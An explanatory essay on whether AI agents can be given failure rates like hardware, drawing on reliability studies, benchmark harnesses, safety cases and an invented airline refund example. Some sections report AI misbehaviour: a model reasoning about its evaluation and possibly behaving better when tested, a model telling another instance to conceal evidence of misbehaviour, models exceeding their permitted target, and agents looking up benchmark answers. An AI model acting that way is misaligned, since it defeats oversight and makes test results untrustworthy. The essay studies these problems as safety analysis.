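Astra's two scores serve different purposes, and neither is the true one. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. An engineer who took 37.3 per cent, the shortfall from a perfect score with the Standard harness, as Astra's nominal failure rate would make the mistake that Hollnagel criticized, because somebody chose that harness as the ordinary condition. But a harness is much easier to control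 than most of the conditions a crew works in. If a company chooses one harness and keeps it, a failure rate for the model and harness together makes as much sense as one for a pump and its motor.

### The same failures or different ones?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the most direct attempt to apply ideas from reliability engineering to agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA. GAIA tasks require a short factual answer, and finding it may involve web searches, calculations or reading files. Each agent attempted each task five times.

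The researchers wanted to separate how often an agent succeeds from whether it succeeds on the same tasks each time. If *p* is the agent's success rate on one task, that task gets a score of

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consider two imaginary agents that both fail in 10 per cent of runs. The selective agent always fails the same tasks, and the erratic agent is equally likely to fail any of them.

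| | Selective agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it fails | The same 10 tasks in 100, every time | One run in ten, on every task |
| Overall failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Failure rate if those 10 tasks become half the work | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chance that a second try fails after a first failure | 1 | 0.10 |

A single rate of 0.10 describes the erratic agent well. It holds for any of these tasks and any mixture of them, and it correctly predicts how often a second try will help. For the selective agent, 0.10 is only the share of difficult tasks in the test, and no task has a failure rate close to that. The selective agent behaves like a deterministic program. Its rate depends entirely on the operational profile, so a company with a different mixture of work will get a different rate.

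Rabanser and his co-authors would still rather deploy the selective agent, because engineers can find the tasks it fails and either fix them or give them to a person. They consider the other agent less reliable, although a single rate describes it better.

Real agents are in between. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the group's latest results, gives outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.87 if its five runs agreed on 80 per cent of the tasks and split four to one on the rest. It would score 0.55 if they agreed on 30 per cent and split four to one on the rest. The researchers call this consistency low, and it would also be low for a company that wants to give every customer the same answer.

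But the scores also show that an agent's chance of success varies greatly from task to task. The most consistent agent succeeded in 79 per cent of runs. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its expected score over five runs would have been about 0.47, but it scored 0.87. The least consistent agent succeeded in about half its runs, and its expected score on the same assumption would have been 0.20, but it scored 0.55. So both agents have tasks they nearly always pass and tasks they nearly always fail. Some of this variation may come from a difference between τ-bench and GAIA, if the scores combine the two. An overall failure rate for either agent therefore depends a good deal on which tasks the testers chose.

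Other studies differ on whether some tasks fail every time. The models tested on *τ-Emotion-Bench* failed some tasks every time they tried them. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) claims the opposite in its title and argues that an audit that runs each task only once will miss damage that agents do.

An agent that fails every task in every run scores 1, so a high score does not always mean good performance. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded in 17 per cent of runs but has a consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others. The measure is also easy to get wrong. A statistical mistake in the group's preprint gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome. Princeton corrected the formula after four readers noticed the mistake. The original formula would have given 0.80 and 0.30 for the examples above, instead of 0.87 and 0.55.

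The runs differed even though the researchers had tried to make them identical. They set the models' "temperature" to zero, so that a model always chooses the most likely next word, though they could not do this for models that reason at length before answering. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to factors such as rounding errors and how busy the provider's computers are. A tester can't control these from outside, so even a fixed model does not get exactly the same context twice.

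They also had each agent rate its confidence after a task, and found that newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated without helping its user decide which answers to check, for example if it succeeds 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent confidence. On τ-bench, only two of the 15 models gave ratings that were even modestly useful for picking out the failures. So a company that wanted to sort its work into easy and hard contexts could not rely on most agents to do it.

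Over the 24 months the study covered, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. The study used one harness for each benchmark, so a different harness might have changed the results, as it did for Astra.

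### Do the effects of conditions multiply?

Rabanser and his co-authors also tested the agents under changed conditions. They made one tool call in five fail, changed the format of the data, and had a language model rewrite the instructions in five ways, with the typing errors and abbreviations of a hurried user. Most agents coped well with the failed tool calls and altered formats, but rewording did more harm. On the Princeton tracker, agents kept between 76 and 96 per cent of their accuracy with reworded instructions.

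Some of that loss may come from the rewording itself, because a language model wrote the new versions and an automatic filter removed only formatting errors and very short texts. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, which makes the question easier. Other rewordings could also have made questions harder.

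Rabanser and colleagues found that the same kind of rewording lowered most leading models' performance only a little on τ-bench, but lowered several of those models' performance a lot on GAIA. They suggest that an agent with a booking system has only a few possible actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, while an agent on the open web may start a different search and move further from the question at each step. If they are right, the damage depends on the combination of the instructions and the agent's freedom to act. An analyst who treated "informal instructions" as a performance-shaping factor, as in first-generation HRA, and measured its multiplier on τ-bench would then get a value too low for GAIA.

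The accuracy figures also don't give a fixed multiplier for the failure rate. If an agent keeps 90 per cent of its accuracy and starts at 80 per cent, it falls to 72 per cent, and its failure rate rises by a factor of 1.4. If it starts at 95 per cent, it falls to 85.5 per cent, and its failure rate nearly triples.

The ARC-AGI-3 results allow a rough test of multiplication, because ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning with each harness. The table shows how far each score fell short of 100 per cent. The last column shows the shortfall an analyst would predict by multiplication from all the Standard harness results and only the "low" result for the Provider Adapter.

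| Reasoning level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Predicted for Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Low | 82.5 | 2.0 | (starting point) |
| Medium | 61.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| High | 45.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Extra high | 40.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Maximum | 37.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Multiplication does better here than the critics would expect. Four of the five predictions are within about a factor of two, even though more reasoning changes the score by up to 45 points with one harness and by only about 3 with the other. The fifth, for the "high" level, is 11 times too large, but a shortfall of 0.1 points could easily be luck. Multiplication also fails to predict that going from no reasoning to a little made Astra worse with the Standard harness but better with the Provider Adapter.

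This result covers one model on one set of games, and it measures a shortfall in score, not a failure probability. The analyst also needed to know that changing the harness divides the shortfall by about 40, which someone had to measure. At Halden, too, analysts often knew which conditions would be difficult but misjudged how much they would matter.

Measuring every combination avoids multiplication, but it is expensive. One Astra run through the games cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings. At those prices, testing all 6,561 combinations of SPAR-H's factors would cost at least $114 million. Most tests are far cheaper, but analysts who study agents will still have to choose which combinations to measure.

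Multipliers also hide the causes of failure in agents, as they do in crews. While checking its test harness, Princeton discovered that agents had failed every GAIA task involving an Excel spreadsheet because the harness lacked software needed to open the files. A better model would have failed too. An analyst with a list of factors might have concluded that spreadsheets are very hard for agents and given them a large multiplier, but with the software installed, spreadsheets might have no effect on the error probability.

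Risk analysts have begun to discuss this problem for AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that some simple models of cybersecurity risk treat their variables as independent, or nearly so, and leave out the fact that a later stage of an attack can succeed only if the earlier ones did. They consider Bayesian networks better but expect experts to struggle to supply accurate probabilities for them. HRA researchers had the same argument, arrived at much the same remedy and met the same difficulty.

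### When the test is itself a context

All of these measurements come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests in ten and never exceeds its authority in those, but does so in 2 per cent of all other runs. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2 per cent, while companies using the model for real work would see 2 per cent. More test runs would reduce the uncertainty around the measured rate without bringing it closer to the rate in real work.

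Crews have the same problem, and theirs is worse in one way because they always know they are in a simulator. Dougherty thought this made them quicker to start feed and bleed than they would be in a real plant. Researchers can at least try to hide a test from a model. The Princeton group found that its harness had been giving agents file locations that contained the name GAIA, and removed the name, but removing one clue doesn't rule out others.

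Recognizing a benchmark can also make a model look more capable than it is. The same group found many cases in which an agent went straight to a website known to hold the GAIA answers. The group blocked the common sites and removed the correct answers from files that agents could read. It made these repairs along with several others, so comparing scores from before and after would not show how much the benchmark's name alone had affected them.

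A falling rate of bad behaviour is therefore hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. It does not think the usual pre-release tests can establish whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, and says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

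### Reruns, copies and updates

The Halden researchers could not tell whether seven failures among ten crews mean that all ten fail 70 per cent of the time or that seven always fail. An engineer could answer the same question about ten AI agents by rerunning each one, because each run can start with no memory of the last.

Five runs per task are too few to measure a low failure rate. An agent that passes a task five times out of five could still have a failure rate as high as 45 per cent on that task, with 95 per cent confidence. More runs would narrow this range, but a thousand runs of each of the 26 airline tasks would still cover only 26 situations. If an agent passed every run, an engineer could conclude with the same confidence only that it would consistently fail no more than 11 per cent of such tasks. This conclusion also assumes that the 26 tasks are a random sample of the work the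 agent will do.

Copies of a model also fail together much more often than two crews would. If a company has a second copy repeat every task as a check, multiplying the failure rates gives a 1 per cent chance that both copies fail. This is correct for the erratic agent, but both copies of the selective agent fail in 10 per cent of cases.

A calculation from the Princeton results shows that the effect is large for real agents too. The most consistent agent fails 21 per cent of the time. If two copies failed independently, both would fail on about 4 per cent of tasks. Given the agent's consistency score, and allowing for the small number of runs, both would fail on about 17 per cent. A second copy would therefore rescue only about one failed task in five, even if the company could always tell which copy was right.

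Copies may share a weakness, but they may also help each other hide faults, which components such as pumps don't do. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An engineer who uses one copy to supervise another therefore can't assume that the two will fail independently. Rabanser and colleagues expect related problems between different models, because developers often train them on similar data, and they want researchers to measure how much the failures overlap. Risk analysts treat such overlaps between pumps as common causes.

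A model's failure rate also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, did so 48 per cent of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The event is well defined and the condition is stated, so these figures meet the first two objections better than most of those above. But the rate for Sol would have been far too high as an estimate for Astra.

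The zero is also uncertain, because a model that goes 100 runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 per cent. OpenAI was also testing its own product. METR's warning about models that learn to avoid detection applies to any result of this kind.

Crews change too, and Dougherty reported that training had made operators more willing to use feed and bleed. But this took years, and the plant kept most of its operators and procedures. A company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a small change to an agent's standing instructions can alter its behaviour. A new version is also not necessarily better in every respect. According to Princeton, the tracker's results show that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models before them but no more reliable on GAIA.

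### Opponents and defenders

Khlaaf opposes giving AI components failure rates as engineers do for hardware. Khlaaf argues that machine-learning models share the problems of ordinary software, whose failures come from its design, and that their unpredictable behaviour, size and complexity make hardware methods even less suitable. The argument about design applies to the selective agent, whose failures an engineer should look for one by one. Unpredictable behaviour is a weaker reason to reject a rate, because a probability is a good description of an agent that fails one run in ten for no visible reason.

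Khlaaf does not reject all probabilities. In an example risk assessment, Khlaaf estimates the likelihood that a language model will produce text that harms some groups more than others at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. That estimate applies to a hazard in a stated use, not to a component wherever it is installed. Hollnagel's position in 1998 was similar, since CREAM also assigned probability ranges to situations.

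Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues argue that regulators who require companies to assess the risks of advanced AI need numerical methods, because otherwise they will get only descriptions that nobody can compare. But they concede that analysts can't list the ways a general-purpose AI system may fail in an open environment, as they can for a reactor. This is the old objection that nobody can list the important contexts in advance. It is stronger for AI because a PRA covers one plant with a few safety systems, while one AI model may book flights, write software and answer legal questions.

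Rabanser and colleagues accept even more of the critics' case. Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. Applying this definition requires a clear idea of failure, a known operational profile and known operating conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues think that agents currently have none of the three. They therefore offer their scores as working measures and do not claim that these are failure probabilities in the engineers' sense.

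They argue that researchers should measure agents now and improve the definitions as they go, as software engineers did when they counted defects before they had a mature theory of reliability. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because those engineers could often follow one program for months as they removed its faults, and describe how its failure rate fell with models of "reliability growth". A newly trained AI model can differ from its predecessor throughout, so last year's failures may be of little use in estimating this year's failure rate.

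## What must accompany a failure rate for an AI component?

Suppose an image classifier recognizes 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines two testers who each try it on 1,000 pictures. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures a failure rate of 6 per cent, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 14 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and on pictures in that proportion the classifier would fail 9.3 per cent of the time.

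Either tester could calculate the 9.3 per cent from existing results by weighting the failure rates for cats and dogs by how common each animal is. The first tester had only 100 pictures of dogs, so the corrected figure would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for a test of 1,000 pictures in the right proportion. The 9.3 per cent applies only if users photograph cats and dogs in that same proportion. A street camera probably records mostly dogs on leads, so the failure rate there would be closer to 15 per cent.

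Wiesbrock, who works for a testing company, wants to test obstacle detection on driverless trains in the same way. The tester divides the operating conditions into classes by weather, track type, signals and so on, estimates how often each class occurs, and draws test cases in those proportions. The tester states how common each condition is and how the conditions depend on each other (summer is warmer than winter, for instance), and an algorithm builds a Bayesian network from this, so nobody has to estimate a probability for every combination.

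The tester should keep dividing the conditions into smaller classes until the failure rate is about the same throughout each class. This rule builds the critics' claim that context matters into the design of the test. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody with realistic resources could follow the rule systematically, but argues that a rough model of the conditions is better than none.

### What a usable figure states

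Rabanser and colleagues found that AI agents in general lack a clear definition of failure, an operational profile and known operating conditions. A company can supply all three if the agent's job is narrow enough. For example, an airline that uses an agent to decide refund requests can define failure as paying a refund that its written rules do not allow, which an auditor can check from the payment record. The airline can also record the agent's model version, standing instructions, tools and harness.

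The airline then tests the agent on 3,300 different requests and uses three months of records to work out how common each kind of request is. The figures are invented.

| Context | Share of requests | Failures in tests | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.80 | 4 of 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.0016 |
| Customer contradicts the booking record | 0.15 | 20 of 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0030 |
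| Request relies on an uploaded document | 0.03 | 30 of 300 | 0.10 | 0.0030 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | Not tested | Unknown | 0 to 0.0200 |
| All requests | 1 | | | 0.0076 to 0.0276 |

The agent wrongly pays between 0.8 and 2.8 per cent of requests, or between about 0.5 and 3 per cent after allowing for chance in the tests. Most of that range comes from the 2 per cent of requests that nobody tested. Dividing all 54 failures by the 3,300 runs gives 1.6 per cent, about twice the true average for the tested contexts, because the testers used more difficult requests than customers send.

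With the separate rates, the airline can also predict the effect of a change in the mix of requests without running another test. If uploaded documents become three times as common and ordinary requests correspondingly rarer, the tested part of the total rises from 0.0076 to 0.0135. The airline could not calculate this from a single overall rate.

Sometimes the separate rates matter more than the overall rate. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. The system misses people with dark skin twice in 100 million cases and people with light skin once in 10 billion. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the target, even though the system is 200 times more likely to miss a person with dark skin. Wiesbrock therefore wants the developer to meet the target for each group separately.

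An operational profile can also change because of the failure rates. If fraudsters discover that the refund agent accepts forged documents, they will send more of them. Weather does not change in response to a train's weaknesses, so Wiesbrock's method suits trains better than it suits a system that people are trying to cheat. Once the airline detects an attack on the refund agent, it should treat last quarter's profile as out of date.

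The figure also no longer applies once the airline changes the model or its setup. At a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues, AI risk experts generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model not only on fixed dates but also when the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable AI model. They wanted analysts to record the assumptions behind each number and the evidence for those assumptions. The airline could then see which rows of its table a change affects.

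### What 3,000 runs without a failure can show

If the refund agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure, the airline can say with 95 per cent confidence, by the same calculation as for the pump program, that the failure rate is below about 0.001. For any large number *n* of such runs, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

This bound applies only to the profile the airline sampled from. If that profile omits kinds of request that make up 2 per cent of real ones, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02, or about 0.021. Another million runs from the same profile would not bring that limit below 0.02.

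Even within the sampled profile, the bound is weak for rare contexts. Uploaded documents make up 3 per cent of requests, so about 90 of the 3,000 runs would involve one. If none of those 90 runs failed, the upper bound on the failure rate for such requests would still be about 0.03.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning tests that allow some failures. Suppose the airline wants at most a 5 per cent chance each of rejecting this agent and of accepting one whose failure rate is 0.001. The airline then needs about 31,500 runs and can allow about 22 failures.

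### When the second check misses the same cases

Many companies will have a person and an AI system check the same work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that testers should judge the pair and not the AI system alone. Current models had identified fewer than 70 per cent of hazards in a laboratory safety benchmark, and its developers concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy. Radpour replies that even such a model can make a laboratory safer by catching some hazards that people miss. If a researcher misses 20 per cent of hazards and the AI misses 40 per cent, Radpour calculates that both miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent.

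This is correct if the two fail independently. But suppose half the hazards are easy to spot and half are hard.

| Hazards | Human misses | AI misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Hard half | 35% | 70% | 24.5% |
| All | 20% | 40% | 12.5% |

The averages are the same as before, but the pair now misses 12.5 per cent of hazards, more than one and a half times Radpour's figure. The failures are still independent within each half, so the error comes from averaging over the contexts before multiplying. In a laboratory where 80 per cent of the hazards are hard, the pair would miss almost 20 per cent. Someone who knows only the two averages can't rule out any joint rate between zero and 20 per cent.

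Radpour warns that correlated errors are the most dangerous case and wants benchmarks to measure them. But Radpour also claims that the errors of people and AI systems remain largely uncorrelated when the AI only gives advice, because a language model does not get tired or stop paying attention. Tiredness may well be a separate cause of failure, but a hazard that barely shows in a photograph is hard for both people and models to spot.

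The calculation also assumes that the researcher looks just as carefully with the AI's help as without it. If relying on the AI raised the researcher's miss rate from 20 to 35 per cent, the pair would miss 14 per cent even with independent failures. A tester can avoid both assumptions by measuring the pair's miss rate directly. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. Radpour's main argument also holds in the example of easy and hard hazards, because a pair that misses 12.5 per cent is still better than a researcher who misses 20 per cent.

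### Where AI risk models get their numbers

An airline can test its agent on thousands of refund requests, but nobody can observe thousands of AI-assisted attacks on a power grid. Jackson and colleagues, who focus mainly on catastrophic misuse of AI, describe three sources of estimates for such events: tests of AI systems, records of past incidents and expert judgement. Tests are most useful for showing that a capability exists, but they do not measure how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident records often omit whether AI contributed to an attack, so analysts have trouble deciding which incidents to count.

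In a method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025, analysts describe an attack step by step. Experts, or language models playing the part of experts, then judge how a model's benchmark score would change the probability of success at each step. Even when the event is well defined, for instance as damage above a certain amount, the benchmark measured the AI in a different context from the attack, and only the experts' judgement connects the two.

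Jackson and colleagues' complaint about treating inputs as independent applies here too, because an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has three steps and attackers succeed at each half the time. If the steps are independent, 12.5 per cent of attacks succeed. If the same well-equipped half of attackers succeed at every step, 50 per cent of attacks succeed. Analysts can model these dependencies, but a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to consider.

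Analysts also cannot check a risk model's results against experience, as actuaries check estimates of flood risk against flood records. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the risk model instead. Researchers could give novice hackers access to an AI, measure how much better they do at a set task, and compare the improvement with the one assumed in the risk model. This would test a conditional probability in a known context, but not the probability of a catastrophe.

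*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad likelihood bands because data are lacking. An assessor traces a path from something the AI system can do, through intermediate steps, to a harm, then chooses one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood bands for a stated period. The highest band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. A table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The assessor also has to record the system's version, intended uses and safeguards, the evidence and assumptions, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong.

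This framework largely avoids the objection about error, because it defines the event as a harm of a stated size, such as a number of deaths. It also handles causes better than a list of factors does, although Leveson, who rejects chains of failures as a model of accidents, would probably object to many of the paths. It answers the objection about context less well. Assessors consider how often opportunities for each step arise, but they include this in the likelihood band, so a company with a different pattern of use can't easily recalculate the band.

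The bands can also hide uncertainty. If a path has three steps and the assessor can only place each conditional probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the probability of the whole path lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. A single band may be too narrow to cover that range. The summary shows only the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. Ten independent scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 100, have a combined probability of almost 1 in 10, but the summary would show the same level for all ten as for one. A reader would notice this only by checking the accompanying table, which counts the scenarios at each level.

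Wisakanto and colleagues published the framework while its workbook was still in initial user testing. They ask team members to compare their reasoning when their estimates diverge, then keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. That should reduce disagreement within a team, but HRA teams using the same method have often disagreed with each other. Researchers should check whether separate teams using this framework put the same scenario in the same band.

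### How confident is anyone in the figure?

The argument behind a stated failure rate may also be wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It may claim that the probability of serious harm is below some limit. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish this probability from how confident a regulator should be in the argument for the claim.

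Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent sure that the airline's tests resemble real use. The reviewer accepts a failure rate below 0.001 if they do, but has no idea what the rate is if they don't. The reviewer's probability that the agent will fail on the next request could be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 0.051. Almost all of this comes from doubt about the tests, so more runs of the same kind would barely reduce it.

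Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in one small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that people could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. The claim had seven components, all of which had to hold. If doubts about the components are independent, 95 per cent confidence in the whole claim requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each. They expect that to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events, and a full safety case has many more components. They note that a different structure might help, such as several separate arguments for the same claim.

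To make the individual estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts. Outsiders can rerun the procedure, but getting a similar answer twice doesn't make it accurate. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when language models estimate the risks of systems much like themselves.

### When a rough number is enough

The airline doesn't need a precise failure rate to decide whether an employee should approve every refund. Suppose approval costs $1 per request, a wrong refund costs $400, and the employee would catch every one. Approval is worth paying for if the agent fails on more than 0.25 per cent of requests. The whole estimated range of 0.5 to 3 per cent is above that, so the airline can decide despite the sixfold uncertainty. If approval costs $8, the threshold is 2 per cent, which is inside the range. The airline should then look at the untested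 requests, because more runs in the other contexts would hardly narrow the range.

Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for AI risk models. Workshop participants thought analysts could combine several weak sources to get an estimate accurate to within an order of magnitude. Two models may also give different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most, and that answer may be all a decision maker needs. The match is less reassuring if the same experts informed both models.

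How rough a number can be and still be useful also depends on whether it is likely to be too high or too low. A risk model covers only some of the ways an AI system could cause harm, so some workshop participants suspected that many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can be enough to show that a safeguard is worth its cost, but a regulator needs an upper bound to show that a system is safe enough to release.

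### When nobody can sample the contexts

The airline could put an upper limit on its agent's failure rate because it knew that untested requests made up only 2 per cent of the total. The developer of a general-purpose assistant may not know what share of future use its tests cover. Without other evidence, it can defend only a range of zero to one for the overall failure rate. An expert could supply a narrower range, but the developer would be relying on the expert's confidence rather than on a sample.

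A more elaborate model doesn't solve this. Workshop participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when data were scarce, because it can make a result look accurate while leaving it very sensitive to guesses. Barrett and colleagues describe a related problem. A developer cannot test an AI for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so it promises to watch for them after release. But the monitoring might fail, so the developer still has to estimate the risk from attacks it can't describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the people affected can withstand an unforeseen attack.

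Analysts can do useful work without probabilities. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model helps even before adding numbers, because it exposes assumptions, missing evidence and steps an attacker could not skip. Wisakanto and colleagues likewise recommend qualitative analysis for the steps in new or highly uncertain paths, although their framework still requires a likelihood band at the end. Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to establish, but thought trying to estimate it could improve a safety case.

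Analysts can write "unknown" in the table for a hazard without a number, as the airline did, and carry the full range into the total, so that they don't treat its probability as zero. Ranking such hazards is harder, as it was with FRAM. Analysts can rank them by severity and the cost of prevention, but if two hazards are equal on both, they still need some view of which is more likely.

Engineers can limit the harm from the airline's untested requests before they know the failure rate. They could let the agent pay up to $100 by itself and send larger refunds to an employee. A strange request could still lead to a mistaken refund, but each mistake would cost at most $100. The airline would also keep a record of every request and have an auditor check a random sample of those that fit none of the tested contexts. After a few months, the airline could replace "unknown" in the table with a rate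 measured for that version of the agent and the requests received so far.
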